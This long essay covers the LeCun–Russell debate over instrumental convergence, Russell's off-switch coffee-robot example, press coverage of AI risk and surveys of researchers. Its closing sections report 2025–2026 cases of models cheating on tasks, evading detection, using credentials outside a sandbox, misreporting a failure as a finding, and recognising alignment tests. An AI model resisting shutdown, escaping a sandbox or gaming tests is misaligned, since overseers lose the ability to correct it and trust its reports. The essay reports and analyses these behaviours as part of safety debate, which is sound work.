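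The dispute is about whether choosing a machine's goal also determines how the machine will pursue it. LeCun and Zador's own examples suggest that it may not. They write that male elephants fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate, which makes dominance a means to mating. A commenter on *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a later forum discussion of LeCun's views, made the same point about animals in general. Human treatment of gorillas is an even better example. People endangered gorillas without needing an urge to dominate them, because they wanted land and timber in the places where gorillas lived.

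The claim about natural selection was reasonable for the AI of 2019, but it is incomplete, because a system trained to imitate human writing can learn to write as if it fears death, even though it did not evolve and no engineer intended it to write that way.

LeCun and Zador expected people to use AI as a weapon, and imagined a third world war fought by armies of superintelligent robots. They wrote that even in such a war, the robots would remain under human command.

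### The robot that fetches coffee

The article started a debate on Facebook, which The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) covered on 10 October. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. ("Instrumental convergence" is another name for Bostrom's point about instrumental goals.)

Elliot Olds, a commenter, restated that point using the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, and complained that LeCun had never addressed it directly.

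Russell then offered a simpler case as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that affect its situation and reward. In this case, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off before it does so, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of the human switching the robot off is *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, because pressing guarantees the coffee. Pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is one in a million. The robot has no fear of death or wish for power, but it acts as if it had both because nothing in its objective counts against pressing the button.

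Russell's example refutes the claim that machines will protect themselves only if somebody builds in the instinct, but it doesn't show that real machines will kill people. The robot in the example has exact information about what the button does and incurs no penalty for pressing it. Zador objected that people would retaliate against a real robot, so killing them would rarely be its best plan. He compared killing people to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the natural choice. Russell answered that his claim was about the model as he had defined it, and that changing the model did not make the claim false.

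LeCun said that simple terms in the objective would easily prevent such behaviour, and in this example he is right. If the designers subtract a penalty *c* for pressing the button, the expected value of pressing it is only 1 − *c*, and the robot will leave the human alone as long as *c* is larger than *p*.

But the robot then has a reason to look for a method that carries no penalty. Zador unintentionally gave an example when he suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. The designers could penalize force fields too, but a cleverer robot may find a third method they have not thought of. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such caveats to write each one into an objective, and that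 companies would be under pressure to sell the machines before getting it right.

### What each side conceded

LeCun resented Russell's suggestion, in an earlier Vanity Fair interview, that people had explained this to him in very simple terms. He said he understood the argument but thought it would "only be relevant in a fantasy world" where people could build superintelligent machines yet gave them objectives without safeguards. He asked, "Why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

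LeCun had earlier argued that a machine would be safe unless someone gave it a dangerous drive, but now its safety depended on someone adding safeguards. Bostrom and Russell could agree with that, since they were asking researchers to work on such safeguards.

| Participant | What they accepted | What they still maintained |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Designing good objectives is hard, and nobody can predict all their effects | People will correct mistakes; an accidental threat to humanity is unlikely |
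| Zador | Making machines share human values is important and unsolved | Killer robots distract from more serious problems |
| Francesca Rossi | The same problem is not easy | Researchers can get closer to solving it |
| Bengio | People can design and train a machine's objective, which gives them more control than they have over one another | A more intelligent machine might defeat their attempts |
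| Russell | Facebook managed to replace a bad objective | Engineers should stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective |

Facebook became the main example. LeCun said it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell answered that this proved his point, because clever engineers had given the wrong objective to a platform connected to billions of people. LeCun thought the story unremarkable, because the company had noticed the side effects and dealt with them.

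Both had a point, since intelligent people do put bad objectives into powerful systems and can sometimes repair the damage. But Facebook's software could not understand that its engineers were about to change it, let alone try to stop them. The coffee robot example matters because the robot has a reason to prevent corrections.

LeCun also said that the robot's self-preservation would disappear once it had delivered the coffee, which is true but doesn't help with an open-ended goal such as making money. He pointed out that even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, as humans are to viruses. He again proposed specialised machines to neutralise dangerous ones, and now said they would "win every time" with similar computing power. Bengio worried that such machines would bring weapons and might have badly designed objectives themselves. LeCun compared them to police with authority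 only over AI, but limiting their authority doesn't guarantee that they will stay within it.

LeCun made his strongest claim when he wrote, "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such." Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since oil companies were not founded to heat the planet. LeCun had already made the claim hard to defend earlier in the debate, when he said that societies sometimes fail to correct the behaviour of corporations and governments, and called this a more immediate existential threat than AI. Nobody needs to design such a failure for it to happen.

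Towards the end, LeCun suggested that the two sides might agree that nobody can foresee every effect of a set of incentives, so people must be able to change objectives and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. He thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine whose bad objective was "(somehow) un-modifiable".

The word "somehow" leaves out most of Russell's argument. A machine that wants coffee has a reason to stop people from making it want tea, because it will fetch less coffee once it wants tea. Whether it could stop them depends on how capable it is when they first notice something wrong. LeCun's method of correcting machines should work well if they misbehave while they are still weak and clumsy, but if they become capable quickly or hide what they are doing, people may notice too late to correct them.

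Bengio raised this difficulty in the last comment of the debate. As agents become more powerful, he wrote, they can exploit flaws in their objectives more easily, and each flaw can do more damage, which "does not leave much time and warning to react". He had suggested earlier that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell might not. The figure was only an illustration, but people could agree on the odds and still disagree on what to do. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing nearly eight billion people amounts, on average, to nearly eight million deaths.

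LeCun also said that the discussion was premature. He wrote that no existing AI was autonomous, because engineers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to any objective. Until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". He was largely right about the systems of 2019, but the question has become much less theoretical since AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026.

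### LeCun's position since 2023

LeCun kept his view when Bengio and Hinton changed theirs. He was still optimistic at a press event in Paris in June 2023 (Fortune, 2023). He dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*. He had no doubt that AI would surpass human intelligence, but thought it would take years if not decades.

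His most famous phrase from that event, "preposterously ridiculous", referred to a narrower claim than some reports suggested. According to 21st Century Chronicle, he was describing the fear that scientists would switch on a superintelligent system and it would take over the world "within minutes". Digital Trends applied the phrase to any talk of an existential threat. LeCun himself soon became less careful about the difference. In 2024, when the Wall Street Journal asked whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot.

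LeCun still used the argument from human behaviour. When he told the journalist Billy Perrigo that the smartest people do not want to dominate others, Perrigo objected that the people who do want to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun answered that many brilliant problem-solvers, himself included, do not want to be anyone's boss. This doesn't meet the objection, because if even a few of many AI systems seek resources, those few will tend to end up with more than the rest.

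LeCun went further on Twitter, writing that leaders often manage people cleverer than themselves and that "AI assistants will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate" (Futurism reproduces the posts). Besides arguing that machines would lack a drive to dominate, he now expected engineers to give them a drive to submit, and he assumed that engineers would know how.

Doug Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character* calls the idea of giving machines moral character laughable, because people had so easily got round the safeguards of existing language models. LeCun can answer that he doesn't think language models are the way to superhuman intelligence, as he explained in Fridman's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (March 2024). He had said at the 2018 panel that truly intelligent machines would first have to learn how the world works by observing it, as babies learn that unsupported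 objects fall. He wants "objective-driven AI", which pursues a goal and has guardrails built into its objective. TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* describes such a guardrail as unbreachable.

An unbreachable guardrail would be better than the penalty in the coffee example, since no amount of coffee could justify crossing it. But a machine can obey a rule against harming people only if it can recognise harm and predict when its actions will cause it. The rule also permits any harmful method its designers forgot to forbid. LeCun's preferred design plans how to achieve an objective, as do the machines Russell was describing, so Russell's argument applies more directly to it than to a chatbot that only answers questions.

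LeCun left Meta, formerly Facebook, around the end of 2025. He discussed his departure and the limits of language models with Heikkilä in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*. By the time he and Manyika published their conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he was executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. His doubts about language models are a reason to expect human-level AI to arrive later or by another route, but not a reason to expect it to be safe.

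In February 2026, at a summit in Delhi, Bengio repeated his case for AI that makes predictions without having goals. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post, discusses the resulting dispute with LeCun over whether AI systems should have goals. Both men now propose to make AI safe by design, Bengio by removing the machine's goals and LeCun by keeping them and relying on guardrails. LeCun's approach therefore requires engineers to get the guardrails right before the machine is capable enough to exploit mistakes in them.

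## How journalists balanced the two sides

In most of the best-known articles, journalists set a few famous outsiders who feared AI against researchers who did not, and left out the researchers who were worried. This made the field look more united than it was. In surveys from 2016 and 2017, AI researchers mostly expected human-level AI to take decades, and most thought other problems were more valuable to work on. But most also agreed that the argument for the danger pointed to an at least moderately important problem.

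### The six cases compared

| Article | Form | How it introduced the two sides | Worried researcher in the same piece? | Headline compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular Science, January 2015 | Column built on interviews | An "anti-artificial-intelligence dream team" against "genuine A.I. researchers" | No | Stronger: "know better", though the answers were mostly about timing |
| Splinter, February 2015 (Ng) | Interview | People "not intimately familiar with today's technologies" against "a guy actually working on artificial intelligence" | One paragraph on Demis Hassabis | Stronger: Ng argued against working on the danger now |
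| MIT Technology Review, January 2016 (Bengio) | Interview | Worried people "are misunderstanding the state of computer science", and Bengio corrects them | No | Stronger, in the subtitle: Bengio wanted people to discuss the consequences |
| MIT Technology Review, September 2016 (Etzioni) | Opinion piece with a survey | "The work of one man", Bostrom, against "the people who should really know" | None quoted; Dafoe and Russell replied six weeks later | Much stronger: Etzioni had not asked about a threat |
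| Axios, July 2017 (Brooks) | News report of an event | Musk, Gates and Hawking against "robotics experts" | No | Slightly stronger: only Brooks's remarks were about regulation |
| Scientific American, September 2019 (LeCun) | Opinion piece | Fear of the Terminator against an AI researcher and a neuroscientist | Not as an author; Russell answered on Facebook | Matches the text, but not Bostrom's argument |

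Of the researchers in the six, Hassabis comes closest to sounding worried, but only mildly. Splinter took his words from another journalist's interview, in which he said that AI could do good or harm and that people had to use it responsibly, and Ng could have agreed with both points.

In their introductions, journalists indicated whom readers should trust before presenting any arguments. The reporter who interviewed Ng wrote that "you can practically hear him facepalming" at Musk and Hawking. In his column, Sofge asked why "random, unsupported comments from anyone", even Gates, should persuade people. Popular Science said in its print article that Musk and Hawking do not necessarily have a solid understanding of AI research, and that few people working in AI are particularly worried, but it gave no figure for "few". This may all be fair to Musk and Hawking, but a reader who learns that Hawking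 was a physicist still does not know whether Bostrom was wrong about machines and their goals.

The balance a reader can expect depends on the form of the article. Etzioni and LeCun wrote opinion pieces, which nobody expects to make the other side's case, but an editor can print a reply, as MIT Technology Review did. In an interview with one person, the reporter can provide some balance by pressing for an answer. Ng's interviewer pointed out that he had not said what forty years of progress might bring, and Knight got Bengio to agree that people ought to be discussing the consequences. Readers probably learned more from these follow-up questions than they would have from a quotation from someone on the other side.

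Headline writers usually made the dismissal stronger. Sherman's Fortune article of March 2015 has the fairly careful headline "Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots", but its web address contains the words "robots pose no threat to humanity". VentureBeat reported Gates's warning on the day he gave it and added that, "ironically enough", Microsoft's own Eric Horvitz had dismissed doomsday scenarios as science fiction. It left out Horvitz's support for early precautions, which would have weakened the contrast with Gates.

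Some headlines were more faithful. Fortune titled Higginbotham's 2016 report on Ng "The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job", which is the danger Ng thought people should worry about. People who took AI risk seriously could also exaggerate a dismissal. When LessWrong users discussed Ng's interview under the title *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, one of them objected that he had not dismissed anything. The discussion also includes a summary of a video in which LeCun agreed with Musk that there would be important issues once human-level AI was near, a remark of little use to reporters who wanted a quarrel between Musk and the engineers. LeCun thought people should already be talking about these issues but not yet acting on them.

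The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom broke the pattern because the most pessimistic person it quoted was Hinton, one of the engineers. Kelsey Piper also broke it in her long explainer for Vox in December 2018, "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity". She set out the argument for the danger so readers could judge it themselves instead of choosing whether to believe celebrities or engineers.

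### Studies of the wider coverage

Six articles are too few to show what most coverage was like. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz (the same Eric Horvitz mentioned earlier) searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated it as optimistic or pessimistic about AI, and marked which of a list of hopes and fears it expressed.

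Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. This does not look like the "A.I. panic of 2015" that Sofge described, at least in one newspaper. But an article praising self-driving cars counts as optimistic even though it doesn't address warnings about extinction.

Fast and Horvitz found that the share of AI articles expressing a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of their study. This finding rests on little data, since the workers marked the fear in only 231 places in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz also counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers had marked it. When they tested this rule on paragraphs about military AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The upward trend is fairly believable because they found a similar rise in Reddit posts, but its exact size is not.

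Two of their examples show how the story changed. In 2009 the Times reported that "a group of computer scientists", impressed and alarmed by progress, was debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. This was almost certainly Horvitz's AAAI panel. In 2015 the paper wrote about the problems that "lead people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking to worry". So the news had covered researchers discussing the worry five years before celebrities began warning about it.

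*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) examined a sample of 399 articles published in five American newspapers between 2009 and September 2018. People from companies were sources in 65% of the articles and scientists in 29%. Threats were the main topic of 34 articles, about 9%.

Trained coders also rated how specifically each article discussed the risks it mentioned. Lost jobs, privacy and misuse scored high, while the threat to human existence scored low. Readers would have learned that some people feared for humanity, but seldom how a machine might cause the harm. This may be partly because nobody can describe this danger as exactly as the loss of a truck driver's job. Still, Bostrom's paperclip example takes about three sentences to explain, and without something like it readers cannot tell whether someone who dismisses the warning has addressed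 it.

British coverage was similar. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen for Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. The outlets often repeated companies' self-interested claims about AI's value, and often said it would transform some area of public life without mentioning disagreement about its effects. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, nearly 60% of the articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities.

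A large share of industry sources could favour either side of the dispute over existential risk, because Musk, Zuckerberg, Ng and LeCun all worked for technology companies. None of the three studies was designed to count how often a worried researcher appeared beside a dismissive one, so they cannot show how typical the six cases were. They do suggest that existential risk was a small part of the news about AI, and that most of the rest was favourable to the companies building AI.

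### Galanos on outsiders and Baum on interests

Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, thinks outsiders had too much influence. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) compiles a chronology of public warnings by prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs between 2014 and 2018. Galanos calls these figures "expanding experts", people with undoubted expertise in one field whose authority the public extends to another. Galanos found traces of their statements in government policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US, but found very few AI experts in the debate. The paper proposes bringing AI experts into policymaking and calls for research into the links between these famous people and the new institutes that study future risks.

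The complaint about authority is fair, because Hawking's fame as a physicist got his opinion of AI onto front pages but was no evidence that he was right. But in the six cases, reporters repeatedly asked AI researchers to settle the matter, and the experts they left out were mostly those who agreed with the outsiders. The remedy would also have had very different results depending on whether a government invited Ng or Russell.

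A specialist who plays down fears of AI to a reporter may know the subject very well and still have an interest in how the public sees it. For the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, who commented on the years from 2017 to 2019. They said that hype could harm their research by leading people to expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to persuade investors and win funding.

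In the *October Newsletter* of 2018, Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, announced a paper on whether people might spread doubt about superintelligence for political ends. His model was the tobacco industry, which for decades cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation. Fossil fuel companies later did much the same with global warming. Baum pointed out that most of the world's largest corporations were now in either computing or fossil fuels, and he worried that technology companies might have both the motive and the money to do it again. He also considered whether people might spread doubt to protect the reputation and funding of AI research.

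Baum was careful to say how little of this had happened. The paper reports only small hints of it and several reasons for doubt:

- Nobody was paying for advertising campaigns against the idea of superintelligence, and most of the discussion was civil. Etzioni even apologised for the comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump.
- Much of the scepticism seemed to be honest, and a single statement can have both an honest and a strategic motive.
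- AI was booming because of real achievements, so researchers had less need to defend their field than in earlier decades.
- Of 45 projects that were trying to build general AI, only two dismissed concerns about its risks.

Baum also took no position on whether the sceptics were right.

Bengio expressed the second motive when he told Popular Science that fear-mongering might drive away students and investors. The commercial motive is harder to find. Ng and LeCun worked for large companies, but so did Horvitz, and the founders of DeepMind signed the 2015 open letter after selling their company to Google, so a researcher's employer was a poor guide to their opinion. Those who warned about the risks had interests too, since institutes that study catastrophic risks, including Baum's, need people to take those risks seriously. Someone's interests are a good reason to check what they say, but they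 cannot show that an argument is wrong. Galanos and Baum both examine the people in the debate, and neither tries to settle who was right about AI.

### What researchers said when someone asked them

Müller and Bostrom's survey had a small and mixed sample, and Etzioni's had no question about danger. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues improved on both in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. They left the subject out of the invitation so that people with strong views would not be more likely to reply, and 352 people (21%) responded.

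The survey's response rate was low. Researchers who did not reply had more citations on average than those who did (4,528 against 2,741) and had worked in the field longer (11 years against 9). The survey therefore slightly under-represents the kind of senior researcher journalists liked to quote, although neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI. A sceptic might also note that Dafoe co-wrote the paper and that the Future of Life Institute helped to fund the work, but the questions are public, so anyone can check them for bias.

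Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, so at least half of those who answered gave it 5% or more. Some respondents also read an excerpt from Russell's argument about badly chosen objectives and said whether it pointed to an important problem. Both camps could quote the results:

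| Question | What a sceptic could quote | What a warner could quote |
|---|---|---|
| When will machines do every task better? | A 50% chance only after 45 years | A 10% chance within 9 years |
| What will the long-run effect be? | The median chance of an extremely good outcome was 20%, against 5% for an extremely bad one | At least half saw a 5% or greater chance of an extremely bad outcome |
| Does Russell's argument point to an important problem? | 61% called it moderately important at most | 70% called it at least moderately important |
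| How valuable is work on it now? | 63% said less valuable than other problems in the field | 36% said at least as valuable |
| Is the argument for an intelligence explosion broadly right? | 50% thought it unlikely | 50% gave it about an even chance or better |
| Should society prioritise safety research more? | 52% wanted no increase | 47% wanted more, and only 11% less |

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account by the team that ran the survey, describes these answers as "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. The premises did have broad support, but only a third of researchers thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as others. The report gives that figure without stating that nearly two-thirds did not. It is also odd to rate a problem that might end humanity as only "moderately important", so some respondents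 may have been thinking of a technical difficulty in setting objectives rather than of extinction.

The most common combination of views was probably that the problem was real but other work was more useful for now. This is close to Ng's original February 2015 remark about productive work, but much further from his later one-line version and further still from the Popular Science headline.

The survey answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. When AI Impacts asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of such machines, the median answer was 40 years away. When it asked other respondents for the probability within 40 years, the median was 30%. Respondents who first considered particular jobs, and then the year when machines could do all of them, said a 50% chance was 90 years away. A reporter could therefore get a near or a distant date from similar people without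 trying to mislead anyone.

Most respondents also thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about dates, although their forecasts varied enormously. This is a good reason to be wary when a researcher tells a reporter what everyone in the field thinks. Ng, for instance, supported his view by saying that most people he talked to shared it.

The dismissers' complaints about the public had some support. Of the 74 people who described what they saw as the main misunderstandings of AI, 13 said that others underestimated how far away general AI was, and 11 mentioned the belief that AI would control people or come into conflict with them. Five blamed poor reporting. Only two said that people thought powerful AI was further away than it was.

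Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, tested this directly by putting the same question to experts and to the public. Early in 2017, 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of the news site The Conversation said when a computer might be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were:

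| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Walsh's readers expected such machines more than twenty years earlier than the experts did. They had come to the survey from an article about a program that had just beaten top poker players, which may have made them more impressed with AI than most people. Even so, the gap supports what Brooks and Ng had said about outsiders. It also supports Etzioni's suspicion of Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, because its respondents gave a median of 2040, almost the same as the readers did.

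People who warned of the risk could still point to the first column of the experts' answers, which gave a 10% chance by 2033 or 2035. Those dates were only 16 to 18 years away, less time than Muehlhauser thought the safety research would need. Walsh also did not ask whether the machines would be dangerous, so his results are no better than Etzioni's as evidence that experts were unworried.

### False balance

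Coverage has false balance when it gives two sides equal standing even though expert opinion or evidence favors one. The best-known example is coverage of global warming. In 2004, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published a study of how leading American newspapers had covered the subject since 1988. About half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes could explain it, although climate scientists largely agreed on the first. By following an ordinary rule of fairness, the reporters had collectively given readers a false idea of the science.

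Both sides of the AI debate could compare themselves to climate scientists. Sofge saw Musk and Hawking as amateurs contradicting the experts. Baum also saw parallels with the climate debate, but he compared technology companies to oil companies and thought some of the doubt about superintelligence might one day serve the same purpose as doubt about climate change.

Neither version fits very well, because there was no consensus among AI researchers for reporters to misrepresent. Half of those who answered Grace and colleagues' survey doubted the argument for an intelligence explosion. Climate scientists could also measure temperatures and carbon dioxide and check their models against the past, while nobody could measure a superintelligent machine. In the six cases, the articles' usual fault was to present a divided profession as if it had one opinion, which is almost the opposite of false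 balance.

An economist writing for Econlib said that journalists could list many very clever people who were worried about AI and many who were not, just as they could for the minimum wage. In economics, he wrote, such lists mean that "we simply don't know enough to know who's right", and if the same was true of existential threats from AI, he was very worried. This is a sensible way to read the two lists, though they can't show that opinion is evenly split.

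A fair article would have separated the questions of when advanced AI might arrive, whether it would be dangerous and whether action was needed, because opinion was divided differently on each. It could have leaned towards the sceptics on timing, while mentioning that many researchers saw some chance of a much earlier arrival. It needed to include at least one researcher from each side of the debate about danger, such as Russell and LeCun, and a brief explanation of how a machine could do harm without malice. It could also have reported that most researchers preferred to work on other problems but few wanted less safety research.

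Journalists writing in early 2015 did not have the surveys of 2016 and 2017, so they could not fairly be expected to reflect these proportions. But Muehlhauser had already reported the views of the most-cited AI authors in December 2014, including the 8% probability they gave to existential catastrophe. The open letter of January 2015 also named several AI researchers who took the long-term danger seriously, among them Russell and Legg. Sofge interviewed two of the people behind that letter, so he knew where to find such researchers when he chose his four two weeks later.

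## Whose judgment has aged better

AI has not caused an existential catastrophe, but this is almost no evidence about who was right. In 2015, someone who saw a 10% chance of catastrophe this century, mostly after 2030, and someone who saw no chance would both have expected humanity to survive to December 2026. Nobody can judge the central claim yet, but both sides based their positions on smaller claims about dates, methods, how machines behave and what was worth working on, and there is now evidence on many of those.

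The researchers who dismissed existential risk were right that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years. They were much less accurate about how soon AI would improve on the software of 2015, and about whether early safety work could produce anything useful. Forecasts by those who warned of the risk range from very good to plainly wrong.

### Superintelligence within ten years

None of the 80 AAAI Fellows who answered Etzioni's survey in March 2016 expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not arrived by March 2026. Eight months later came the result that makes people wonder how much longer superintelligence will take.

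On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he found it working with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled it by the next day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement, and several separately written checkers accepted every step.

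Bostrom's definition, which the Fellows had in front of them, covers practically every field. The proof is excellent evidence of creativity in one field, mathematics, though a human expert also worked on it.

The evidence from ordinary office work is far less impressive. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks its own staff regularly do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would an employee's work. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call "still a failed task". In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Newer models did not pass either. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable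 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six met the standard.

Epoch's test is somewhat harsher than it looks. When a model became good enough at making basic charts, Epoch removed that task and partly automated the work, so the remaining tasks are by design ones that models still fail. Epoch also holds models to the standard of a specialist employer. Even so, a system much smarter than the best humans would not mistake its own faulty settings for a discovery.

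Mollick (2026) reaches a similar verdict in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, though he starts from a friendlier view. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He had it rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with a page for each of 35 major works. He thinks this would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in the result. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", the second was a children's game with bells, and the model identified neither problem until he complained.

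The Fellows were right, and they would still have been right if the window had ended in December. Human-level AI is a much closer call. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived when GPT-6 Astra came out in September. He had a product to sell, but he has a reasonable case if human-level AI means doing most intellectual work about as well as a typical person, because Epoch and Mollick were comparing the models with experts.

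Fifty-four of the Fellows chose "more than 25 years", an answer nobody can judge until 2041. The much longer estimates already look poor. Ng spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, and Brooks thought a machine that could outwit people was centuries away. These estimates could still prove right, but very little from the last five years supports them.

Experts kept making this mistake after ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving a problem as hard as those on the Millennium Prize list, which includes the Riemann hypothesis, within 27. AI solved a problem that hard in three years. One could object that Alpöge guided the work, but that hardly makes 2050 a good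 forecast.

Researchers have also erred in the other direction, expecting machines to master many tasks sooner than they did. Of the 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, 15 had later expected dates in 2023. Machines then improved surprisingly fast at mathematics.

### The path from the methods of 2015

Bengio's interview of January 2016 is the easiest dismissal to mark, because he told Knight what machines could not yet do.

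The first missing ability was learning without labels. This problem is largely solved for language, because language models now learn mostly by predicting the next word of ordinary, unlabeled text. Bengio also pointed out that people and animals learn differently, which is still true. Models are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and Ng made the same complaint about translation software in 2015.

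Bengio's test of understanding was whether a machine could answer any question about a paragraph. Chatbots have passed it for most paragraphs since about 2023. The remaining failures are subtler. For example, Mollick's model gave a confident explanation of the rhythm of poems without checking what Auden had written about them.

He also expected that researchers would have to combine deep learning with older work on reasoning and logic. This has turned out half right. Fluent language came from training larger networks on more data, without the older methods. But the Riemann proof depends on Lean, a traditional rule-based system, to verify that 17 million lines written with a neural network's help contain no mistakes.

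The claim about self-improvement matters most for Bostrom's argument. Bengio thought such improvement was slow and narrow. Models still do not rewrite themselves as they work, but they now do a good deal of the research used to build their successors. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the trend is more believable than the exact share. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described GPT-6 Astra as the automated research intern he had been waiting for.

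METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a better idea of the size of the effect. In this pilot, people had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, and each was randomly assigned one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was small and covered only one task, and making a program run faster is easier to measure than having a good idea. Still, the result is a sign that machines have begun to supply some of the effort in Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty. How fast the difficulty is rising remains almost as uncertain as it was in 2014.

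Ng was right, strictly speaking, that the software of 2015 offered no realistic path to dangerous AI, since speech recognisers did not grow into chatbots. But that gave people very little reason to relax. One of the new ideas he thought necessary, the transformer, came out in June 2017, little more than two years after he spoke, and it was another kind of neural network.

Many researchers still doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. They may be right that something is missing, but something was also missing in 2015, and researchers soon found it.

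### Machines that act against instructions

Etzioni and LeCun expected machines to have no purposes of their own, and Russell answered that a machine could resist people because resistance helped with its task. Safety tests and real incidents from 2025 and 2026 fit Russell's account better. Models have cheated on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and left closed test environments. They seem to have done this mostly to finish a task or score well, so no one had to build in a desire for power. The sceptics can fairly reply that nobody has shown a model wanting anything for its own sake, but Russell never predicted that.

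LeCun's later position, that engineers would notice bad behaviour and correct it, has more support. In tests that Help Net Security reported in November 2026, Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used login credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. If that drop carries over to ordinary use, it is the kind of correction LeCun described.

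Good behavior in tests may not carry over to other settings. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test. Nobody can yet reliably tell whether a model that suspects a test is behaving well only for that reason, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, or behaving as it would anywhere else.

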